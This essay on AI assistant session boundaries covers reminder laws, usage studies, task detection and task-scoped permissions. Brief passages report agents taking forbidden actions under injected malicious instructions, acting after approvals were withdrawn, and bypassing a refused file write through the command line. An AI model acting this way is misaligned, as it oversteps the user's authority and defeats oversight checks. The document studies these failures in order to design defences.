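A worked example shows how much depends on the undefined words. A 15-year-old talks to her assistant on a Saturday, starting at 08:00. Each exchange lasts four minutes, a new one starts every 20 minutes, and there are 30 in all. The last ends at 17:44, so from first word to last her day with the assistant covers

29 × 20 + 4 = 584 minutes,

or 9 hours 44 minutes. She spends only 30 × 4 = 120 minutes of it talking.

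The table shows how many notices she would get if each law covered her assistant and the company knew her age. New York's figures include the opening notice.

| How the company counts | What it finds | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute idle timeout | One interaction of 9 hours 44 minutes | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 10-minute idle timeout | 30 interactions of 4 minutes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
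| Total time spent talking | 2 hours | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the 30-minute timeout, the California reminders arrive at 11:00, 14:00 and 17:00, each just as she starts a new exchange. Each time, she has already been away from the assistant for 16 minutes, so the advice to take a break would seem silly.

Because her pauses last 16 minutes, she would get none of the three California reminders if a company shortened its timeout from 17 minutes to 15. The company might do so for reasons unrelated to her wellbeing. For example, the AI glasses described in the first section end a conversation after two minutes of silence to keep the model's context short. If a developer used the same boundary for reminders, she would never get one.

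The assistant can also change the count by speaking first. If it told her about a late bus or a new message halfway through each pause, and the company counted these alerts as activity, no gap would last longer than about eight minutes. Even with the 10-minute timeout, her use would then count as one interaction with three California reminders, although she had talked no more than before.

Her brother talks to the assistant from 22:30 until 01:25 every night without a pause, which adds up to more than 20 hours a week. Each session lasts 2 hours 55 minutes, so he never gets a California break reminder. Under the Chinese rule he would get a reminder at 00:30, and New York's law would require only the opening notice.

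### The EU's first interaction

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must give this notice no later than the first interaction. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

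The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give two versions of when a notice is due. In one passage, the Commission expects a single prominent notice before the first interaction with a particular person to be enough in most cases. In another, it asks for a notice at least once at the start of an "interactive session", which it does not define. For a website's chatbot, the two versions may have nearly the same effect. For the girl's assistant, the first would mean a single notice when she first uses it, and the second could mean 30 on a Saturday.

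The first version seems closer to the Commission's aims, because the Commission also warns in its guidelines that people stop paying attention to notices they see too often. But it adds that periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier contexts, such as conversations with children or people in emotional distress. The guidelines also cover AI agents whose actions people need to stay aware of. For voice assistants, the Commission suggests reminders in longer interactions, especially after interruptions, which are very common with ambient assistants.

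The duty also applies separately to each person. If a man has used his kitchen assistant for a year and his sister speaks to it for the first time, she is entitled to a notice. The assistant would have to recognise that the voice is new, or repeat the notice often enough that every visitor hears it. A permanent label next to the text box would avoid the problem on a screen, but a speaker has nowhere comparable to put one.

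Agents have more to disclose under the guidelines. An agent that phones a restaurant should say that it is an AI and who it is calling for. It should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as authorisation, and at every new interaction. The rule does not cover a booking made entirely between two computer systems.

The Commission treats AI in a home appliance as obvious enough to need no notice if it only helps people operate the appliance. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes this exception much more broadly, as covering home AI assistants in devices limited to the domestic environment. An oven that explains its own settings would qualify under either wording, but a kitchen speaker that discusses the user's divorce would qualify only under the Slovenian one. Companies would be unwise to rely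 on the summary, because the Commission wants them to interpret the exception narrowly. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

### What companies added themselves

OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT in August 2025, before any of the three timed rules took effect. The reminders appear during "long sessions", but the announcement did not say how long that is. A company that doesn't publish its threshold can adjust it as it learns what helps, but outsiders can't check whether it chose the threshold to protect users or to avoid annoying them.

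Other measures depend on the time of day, the length of a session or total use in a day. OpenAI's parental controls, added a month later, let a parent set quiet hours during which a teenager can't use ChatGPT. Character.AI, a companion app, had already introduced a notice after an hour-long session. In the autumn of 2025 it also limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, as a step towards ending such chats for them by 25 November. Quiet hours would have blocked the brother every night. The daily limit would have cut him off after two hours, and his sister would have just reached it on her Saturday.

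An operating system is well placed to apply limits of this kind. Apple and Google already let users and parents see how long someone has spent in each app and set daily limits. But a spoken conversation with an assistant may take place with no app on the screen, so the system would need to count talking time separately.

### When safeguards weaken

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could degrade as a conversation grew, a problem that break reminders aren't designed to solve. For example, when a user first mentions suicidal intent, ChatGPT might correctly direct them to a crisis hotline, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

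The three-hour timers don't measure the amount of text in a conversation, which is the relevant length here. A fast typist can fill a conversation in an hour. Someone who returns to the same chat for five minutes a day builds up 30 hours of conversation in a year without setting off a reminder. Siri AI keeps old conversations open to new questions, so a single chat could grow this way for as long as the user kept returning to it.

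Starting a new conversation would shorten the text but lose earlier warning signs. If a person mentioned suicide on Monday and asked an ambiguous question about medicine on Tuesday, a model with no record of Monday would treat it as just a question about medicine. OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced in 2026, are meant to carry such signs forward without the whole chat. The company had also worked on long conversations, and in October 2025 it estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in a set it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong. The models could therefore fail in up to one in 20 of these hard cases, though they should do better in ordinary conversations.

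A developer could run a safety check at fixed intervals within a conversation, for example every 20 messages, using a separate model that reads a short summary and the latest exchange. The check would work equally well whether the conversation lasted an evening or a year.

### What the studies measured

The best-known experiment on chatbot use and loneliness ran for four weeks and had 981 participants. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published it in March 2025 as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned each participant a way to use ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (open-ended, personal or impersonal). People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and spend less time with other people.

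This is some evidence for watching daily totals, but it doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. The experiment is also of little use to lawmakers considering a threshold of two or three hours, because participants averaged only about five minutes a day.

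Later work suggests that the chatbot's manner also matters. In trials with 3,532 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, users came to enjoy relationship-seeking models less, but they showed growing signs of attachment and more desire for future AI companionship. A month of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. De Freitas and colleagues, however, found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion, and that this effect held up over a week. Both findings could be true, since a chatbot can relieve loneliness after each conversation without improving people's psychological or social health over a month.

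None of these experiments tested a timed reminder. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that reminders that a chatbot isn't human will help people who knowingly seek one out, and warn that they could hurt some users. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human. A reminder gives them no new information, and it could distress an isolated person by making them think about the fact that nobody is listening. Their argument applies more to the "not human" part of the notice than to the advice to take a break. California requires both in the same message, so even a careful study of that message might not show which part had an effect.

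Companies could settle much of this by experiment, at least where the law leaves them free to vary the message. They could randomly give some users a break suggestion, some a "not human" notice, some both and some neither, then compare sleep, loneliness and use after a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a trial needs roughly

n = 16/d²

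people in each. A reminder is a small intervention, so its effect might be only 0.1 standard deviations. The trial would then need about 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 in all. That is far more than the 981 in the OpenAI and MIT trial, but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

### Length, total, time of night or dependence

Different measures identify different people. The table adds two invented adults to the brother and sister. One is a blind man whose assistant reads to him for five hours without a pause. The other is a widower who talks to his assistant for 20 minutes every evening and has stopped returning his friends' calls.

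| User | Longest unbroken use | Daily total | After midnight? | Sign of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | 4 minutes | 2 hours | No | None |
| Brother | 2 hours 55 minutes | 2 hours 55 minutes | Yes | Lost sleep |
| Blind man | 5 hours | 5 hours | No | None |
| Widower | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | No | Withdrawal from friends |

A three-hour limit on either unbroken use or the daily total catches only the blind man, who uses the assistant much as other people use their eyes. A two-hour limit would also catch the brother, but no plausible time limit would catch the widower. Some of these mistakes are easy to fix. The blind man could switch off a reminder meant for conversation, and the system could exclude reading aloud from its count.

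The time of night is the most useful measure for the brother, because it is 01:25 and he has school in the morning. None of the four laws has a general night-time rule, perhaps because the right hour varies from person to person. A nurse who works nights, for example, may only be free at 03:00. People could set the hours themselves, as parents do with ChatGPT's quiet hours, and the assistant would only have to check the clock.

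These measures require little information about the user and no record of what anyone said. A timer for unbroken use requires only the times of the interaction's start and the last exchange. A daily total is a single number, which a person's devices could share in encrypted form and delete at midnight.

Tracking becomes more intrusive when a rule applies only to particular people. California requires the reminder only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, so companies have some reason not to find out. China requires providers to identify minors, but they can do that only by checking adults too. On a shared kitchen speaker, tracking each person's use also requires the assistant to tell voices apart. Tracking the household's total use would avoid voice recognition, but the assistant might then tell a mother to take a break because her son had been talking to it all afternoon.

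Dependence is closest to the harm that worries lawmakers, and the hardest to measure without reading private conversations. To notice the widower's withdrawal, an assistant would have to know that his friends had called and that he hadn't called back. An assistant in a phone's operating system may well have access to that information, but a chatbot on a website doesn't. China's rules require providers to act on signs of dependence, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life appears to be in danger. A phone could look for signs of dependence without sending anything to the company, but contacting someone in an emergency discloses information about the user.

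An assistant could find out less intrusively by asking. The OpenAI and MIT trial measured loneliness and dependence with questionnaires, and an assistant could offer its user a few similar questions once a month and keep the answers on the phone. Some people would skip them, probably including some who most needed to answer. But the widower might admit on a short private form that he had stopped seeing his friends, and the assistant could then suggest that he call one of them back.

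## Separate boundaries for task, person, purpose and time

One kind of session can't suit all three of these cases. The widower's withdrawal from his friends builds up over months, while the restaurant search lasts one night. When a visitor asks a kitchen speaker about its owner's medical results, the assistant has about a second to decide whether to answer.

Six units could replace it: an idle timeout, a conversation, a task, a device, a person or a calendar day. The table shows how each does on four tests, based on judgement rather than measurement.

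| Unit | Can software detect it? | Is it hard to evade? | Does it match the harm? | Can the user understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle timeout | Yes, with a clock, if it ignores the agent's own actions | No. One tap restarts it, and waiting ends it | Only for a device that someone has left unattended | Partly. Few people know how long it is |
| Conversation | Yes if the user opens and closes it, otherwise only by guessing | No. Anyone can start a new one | Partly. Some safeguards weaken in long chats | Yes on a screen, less so by voice |
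| Task | Yes if the user states it, but it is hard to infer | Partly. A task can grow a little at a time | Well for permissions, badly for misuse spread over many tasks | Yes. "Until you've booked the table" is clear |
| Device | Yes | No. The user can pick up another one | For theft or loss, but not for work on a server | Yes |
| Person | Yes with a face scan, less reliably by voice | Fairly, unless people share an account | Well for privacy, usage limits and misuse | Yes |
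| Calendar day | Yes, with a trusted clock | Partly. Two allowances meet at midnight | For total use, but not for permissions | Yes |

Timeouts, devices and dates are easy to detect and mostly easy to get around. Tasks and people are harder to detect but match the harms much better. No unit does well on all four tests, so a designer should choose the unit for each rule individually.

An idle timeout still suits some uses. Halfaker and colleagues thought that a method for detecting tasks was too complex to replace timeouts in ordinary web analytics. A company that wants to know how often people use its assistant can accept having two errands grouped into one burst of activity. The same mistake matters more if permission for one errand then covers the other.

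### Why a pause doesn't end a task

Search engine researchers have worked on a similar problem for more than 20 years, because a search log doesn't mark where one task stops and another starts. Many used timeouts. *Discovering Tasks from Search Engine Query Logs* (Lucchese, Orlando and colleagues, 2013) describes thresholds ranging from 1 to 50 minutes.

In 2008, Jones and Klinkner found that fixed timeouts were of limited use for separating search tasks, according to *A Re-classification of Information Seeking Tasks and Their Computational Solutions* (2019). People switch between tasks and nest small ones inside larger ones, so a pause can fall in the middle of a task and a new task can start without one. Jones and Klinkner instead trained a program to recognise tasks from the timing of searches and changes in their wording. *Extracting Hierarchies of Search Tasks & Subtasks via a Bayesian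 Nonparametric Approach* (2017) cites a later finding that more than half of search sessions contain more than two tasks.

Suppose a man searches for "new york hotel", checks a football score and then searches for "waldorf astoria", all within three minutes. A timeout would put all three searches into one session, although the score has nothing to do with his trip. Comparing words wouldn't link the two hotel searches, because they have none in common. Lucchese and colleagues, who use the hotel searches as an example, compared meanings using Wikipedia and Wiktionary. They also let a task include searches that were not next to each other.

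*Extracting Hierarchies of Search Tasks & Subtasks via a Bayesian Nonparametric Approach* warns that linking each new search to an ongoing task often builds a long chain that contains many different tasks. The man's hotel search could lead to nearby restaurants, then to restaurant jobs, then to income tax. Such a chain only makes a search log untidy, but a permission to spend money that lasted as long as the chain might never expire.

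Agents make timeouts even less reliable. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that AI agents sent to a research search service. Agents often send several requests at once, so a short gap doesn't show that two requests belong together. The researchers grouped requests by meaning and also started a new session after any gap of more than 10 minutes. This cutoff made little difference to their data, because only 0.92% of the pairs that their classifier judged continuous were further apart. But the agent in the restaurant search checks the site every ten minutes, so if each gap ran a second over, the cutoff would split one night's work into more than 30 sessions.

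People at computers also switch between content too often for a permission to end at every switch. *Activity Frames* (2026) cites research in which people switched to different content about every 19 seconds. They often go back to what they were doing before. *FOCAL* (2026) includes 100 test sessions in which a user leaves one task for another and then returns, to see whether software can pick up the first task again. An assistant that can't do this might ask for the same permission twice in five minutes.

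### Finding tasks in conversations

Conversations with assistants mix tasks too. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the user messages in 2,155 conversations by how they related to earlier ones. First requests made up 25.2% of messages, and completely new requests later in a conversation made up 12.5%, or about one change of task for every two conversations. Participants had only ten minutes for each task they chose and could open a new chat whenever they liked, so everyday chats that stay open for weeks probably mix more tasks.

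Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, divided more than 1.1 million prompts from ChatGPT and Gemini users into about 395,000 topics of roughly three prompts each. They treated each short chat as one topic. In longer chats, they generally started a new topic when a prompt shared no uncommon words with the one before, unless the prompt was too short to judge. This rule is fast enough to run on a million prompts, but in a long chat it could separate a prompt about "the Waldorf Astoria" from one about "the New York hotel", even when both mean the same place.

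Language models can compare meanings directly. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined unrelated conversations and tested whether ten models could find where the topic changed. They scored each model with F1, which combines the share of real changes it found with the share of its reported changes that were real. A perfect score is 1. The best scores were 0.98 for factual questions and 0.86 for personal chat, both when a phrase signalled the change. Most models did worse when the change came later, which is a problem for an assistant whose conversations stay open indefinitely. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

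A model can also detect a change of topic without setting aside the earlier messages. GPT-4o mini scored highest on personal chat without a signalling phrase, at 0.81, but at every change of topic it marked some earlier messages as still relevant. An assistant with this fault could detect that its user had moved on from her prescription to her shopping, and still use the prescription when writing the shopping list.

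Tests on joined conversations make the problem look easier than it is. In *CobSeg* (2026), an older method called TextSeg scored 94.3 out of 100 on joined dialogues but 44.9 on personal chats in which annotators had marked the topic changes. In *When F1 Fails* (2025), Coen argues that topic changes are often gradual and that no single level of detail is correct for marking them. In Coen's tests, adjusting how readily a program marked a new topic changed its score more than switching to another method.

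Someone planning a holiday may be doing one task (the holiday), two (flights and a hotel) or ten. Any of these divisions could be sensible for organising notes. But if a permission covers a whole task, the division determines whether a user who approved a $12 seat has also approved a $900 flight. Topic detection is therefore useful for choosing which old messages to show the model, but a poor way to decide what the assistant may do.

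### Permissions that name the task

A developer can avoid most of this guesswork by having the user state the task and then checking each action against it. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose a system called PAuth that does this. OAuth, the usual way to let one service act in a user's account on another, grants permission for a type of action. A user who wants to send Bob $100 has to let the agent make transfers, and nothing in that permission mentions Bob or $100. PAuth treats the task itself as the permission:

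1. A user asks her agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account.
2. Each bank uses a language model to work out which request it should receive. Chase expects one transfer to Citi, for a quarter of whatever balance Citi reports.
3. Citi reports a balance of $400 and signs the figure so that the agent can't alter it.
4. Chase accepts a transfer of $100 to Citi. If the agent asks for $101, or tries to pay somebody else, the system asks the user.

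No permission remains once the task is complete. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 requests that the researchers had altered, for example by changing the amount. But it assumes the task is unambiguous and the user reviews it carefully before submitting. An ambiguous request such as "Find us somewhere nice on Friday" would need several clarifying questions first.

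Simpler limits can also prevent harm. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, exposed five small models to malicious instructions, recorded the action each model chose, and replayed that action under different permissions. With broad permissions, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the decisions caused harm, depending on the model. With permissions limited to the task, none did, and the system refused no permitted request. The models still chose 2,054 forbidden actions, but the limits blocked them. Hagverdiyev supplied the limits for each task, so the experiment doesn't show that software could work them out from a user's request.

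A permission can also go out of date. The 2026 survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this "authorization decay". An access token may expire before the task is complete or remain valid afterward. The survey lists task completion among the events after which a system should withdraw an agent's authority.

For overnight work, the most important check comes just before an action takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reviewed 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed.

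Suppose the woman in the restaurant case approves a booking with no deposit, and the restaurant then adds a $40 deposit. She approves the new terms and then withdraws that approval, but forgets about the first one, which is still in force. If a program checked separately whether any approval is in force and whether she has ever approved the current terms, it would find that both are true and charge her $40. Neither approval meets Santos-Grueiro's requirement that a single approval be in force and cover the current terms.

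The service has to make this check because agents often don't. All five models in the study mostly went ahead when nothing alerted them that an approval had been withdrawn, even when they could have looked it up. In a coding test, agents published all 12 changes whose approval had been withdrawn without notice. With the check in place, they published none where approval had been withdrawn, and in 11 of the 12 cases they then published to a different place where they still had permission.

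### Four rules in place of one session

Together, these results suggest replacing the session with four rules, each with its own boundary.

| Rule | What ends it | Support from research or products | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions end with the task | Completion, cancellation or an expiry date | Tests by Sharma and colleagues, Hagverdiyev and Santos-Grueiro | That software can set good limits from vague requests |
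| Access to private data ends with presence | A locked screen, a timeout or a change of speaker | NIST's time limits and the Windows Hello check in Recall | That a change of voice is a reliable signal |
| Memory stays with its purpose | A change of purpose, unless the user allows the transfer | Proposals by KC and colleagues and by Chung and Badhe, plus a filter tested by Goel and colleagues | That separate stores work better than checking each use |
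| Limits and monitoring follow the person | Time passing in a rolling window | Time-based usage limits and Magnet's monitoring of each user | That this works on shared devices |

The combination is new, and no experiment supports it as a whole. Separating memory by purpose has the weakest support. Chung and Badhe give their highest score only to systems that block transfers between contexts by default, but this is only a proposal. Chen and colleagues conclude from their review that assistants should preserve "person-specific boundaries" throughout an interaction, which supports the rules on presence and on counting by person.

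The rules have to work independently. When the woman locks her phone, access to her private data should end, but the restaurant search should continue. The task permission therefore needs to include the few facts the booking requires, such as her name, her phone number and the size of her party. At 02:10, the agent can then book a table without access to her mailbox.

### One Tuesday under the four rules

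Suppose the woman's assistant follows all four rules. On the day of the restaurant search, she also asks a health question on her phone, and in the evening she has her brother and a friend over for dinner.

| Time | What happens | What ends | What persists | What she sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:10 | She unlocks her phone with her face and asks whether her new blood pressure tablets could be making her dizzy. The assistant reads an email from her pharmacy | Permission to read the email, once she has her answer. Access to her health notes, when the phone locks | The name of the tablets, in her health notes. One request in her 24-hour count | "Read 1 email. Saved 1 health note", with a delete button |
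| 19:30 | She asks the kitchen speaker for a dessert recipe. Her brother asks it what she was talking about earlier | The recipe task, when they finish cooking | Her request in her own count, and his in a count for guests | The speaker tells him that it doesn't discuss people's earlier conversations |
| 21:00 | She starts the restaurant search | Access to her private data, when the phone locks | Permission to book one table for four on Friday, without a deposit, until Friday at 17:00 | The limits on one screen, which she approves |
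| 02:10 | A table comes free and the assistant books it | The booking permission and the checks, including those by any helper agents | The reservation. One booking in her 24-hour count of important actions | Nothing, because she is asleep |
| 07:00 | She picks up her phone | Nothing | Her health question in the count until 13:10 | "Booked at 02:10 after 31 checks. Permission ended" |

No count returns to zero at midnight, when she goes to bed or when she moves from the phone to the speaker.

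The speaker should give her brother the same answer whether or not she had said anything private. "I can't tell you, that's confidential" would reveal that she had said something private.

The dinner example also shows a risk of separating memory. Some blood pressure medicines interact badly with grapefruit. If the recipe contained grapefruit, an assistant that kept cooking and health memory completely separate would read it out without a warning. If it warned her aloud, her brother and friend would learn about the tablets. A better design would let information into the health notes but not out of them. Her phone could compare the recipe with the notes and show "Check this recipe before you eat", hiding the reason until she passes a presence check. She might still miss the message, so the risk of a dangerous reaction may justify warning her aloud.

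The limits on the booking could still make her lose the table if the restaurant asks for a deposit, so the approval screen at 21:00 should let her say whether she would pay one.

### Complexity and wrong guesses

Four rules give engineers more to get wrong than one. Even with just two boundaries, Microsoft's agent workspace had a problem in which an open conversation kept a computer awake. Checking permissions just before an action added less than a millisecond on average in Santos-Grueiro's tests, but every route to the action has to pass through the check. Li and colleagues found that when a coding agent's file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the command line. For a feature that does only one thing, such as placing a single grocery order, one boundary is simpler and probably safer.

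Users need one screen that lists what the assistant is still doing, what it can still access and when each item ends, rather than four timers to manage. A company could test in an afternoon, with a few dozen users, whether people understand this screen better than today's settings.

The assistant will sometimes misjudge where a task ends. In the conversations that *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) uses to train a memory system, the topic continued about four times as often as it changed. At that rate, 100 messages a day would include about 20 changes. Suppose a detector misses 14% of them, and 14% of the changes it reports are false, which gives an F1 of 0.86. It would miss about three changes a day and report about three that didn't happen.

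If permissions depended on this detector, the assistant would carry about 20 of them a week into the wrong task. A missed task change does much less damage when each permission names the action it allows. If the detector misses the end of a restaurant booking, the assistant still can't pay the gas bill, because its permission covers only booking one table. The detector's mistakes would mainly affect which old messages the model receives.

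Misidentifying a person also does less damage if voice recognition can only lock private data, never unlock it. If the smart speaker mistakes the brother for the woman, his question counts against her allowance, but her health notes stay locked.

### More records about people

The four rules could lead a company to collect more data than a single session timer would. A label such as "health" is itself sensitive because it shows that somebody asked a health question, even if nobody can read the question. PAuth also sends the user's task to the services involved, so a bank might learn why the user wants to move money.

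Some of this record-keeping is avoidable. A household that uses its speaker for music and timers can share one count. The phone can keep the labels and totals and send a company only what that company needs to enforce its own limits. A user could also split a task before submitting it, so that the restaurant learns about the table but not the anniversary she is planning. Even so, an assistant that separates people and purposes needs some information about both. For a person who lives alone and never asks it anything private, the protection may not justify the extra records.

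### An off switch and a nightly restart

A much simpler design would have a visible off switch and restart the assistant every night, ending every session. Everyone understands "off", and the restart would clear forgotten permissions within a day. The assistant would not need to recognise voices or guess at tasks.

Restarting an assistant on a schedule raises the problem of what to do with unfinished work. A restart at midnight could cancel a search for a restaurant table two hours before one came free. If the assistant restored the search afterwards, it could also restore a news digest the user had forgotten about, and the restart would have achieved little. Task permissions with expiry dates would show which tasks the user still wants, so the assistant could keep the search and drop the digest.

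A nightly restart also doesn't help the woman at dinner, when the speaker is on and her brother is asking questions. If restarting cleared usage counts and misuse totals, anyone near a limit could restart the assistant to reset them, so both would have to persist across restarts, as they do in a rolling window.

The switch has to stop work wherever it is running. A button that cuts power to a microphone is easy to trust but does not stop an agent in a data centre. Even on the user's own computer, a stop command can fail to stop the work, because a task's identifier may refer only to a wrapper around the process that does it, as Li and colleagues found.

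For a speaker that only plays music and sets timers, an off switch and a nightly restart are probably enough. An assistant that spends money or remembers medical questions also needs the four rules. It should still have the switch, because a user who sees something going wrong shouldn't have to work out which boundary to use. One press should stop listening, cancel tasks and lock private data on every device. The screen should then list anything still running.
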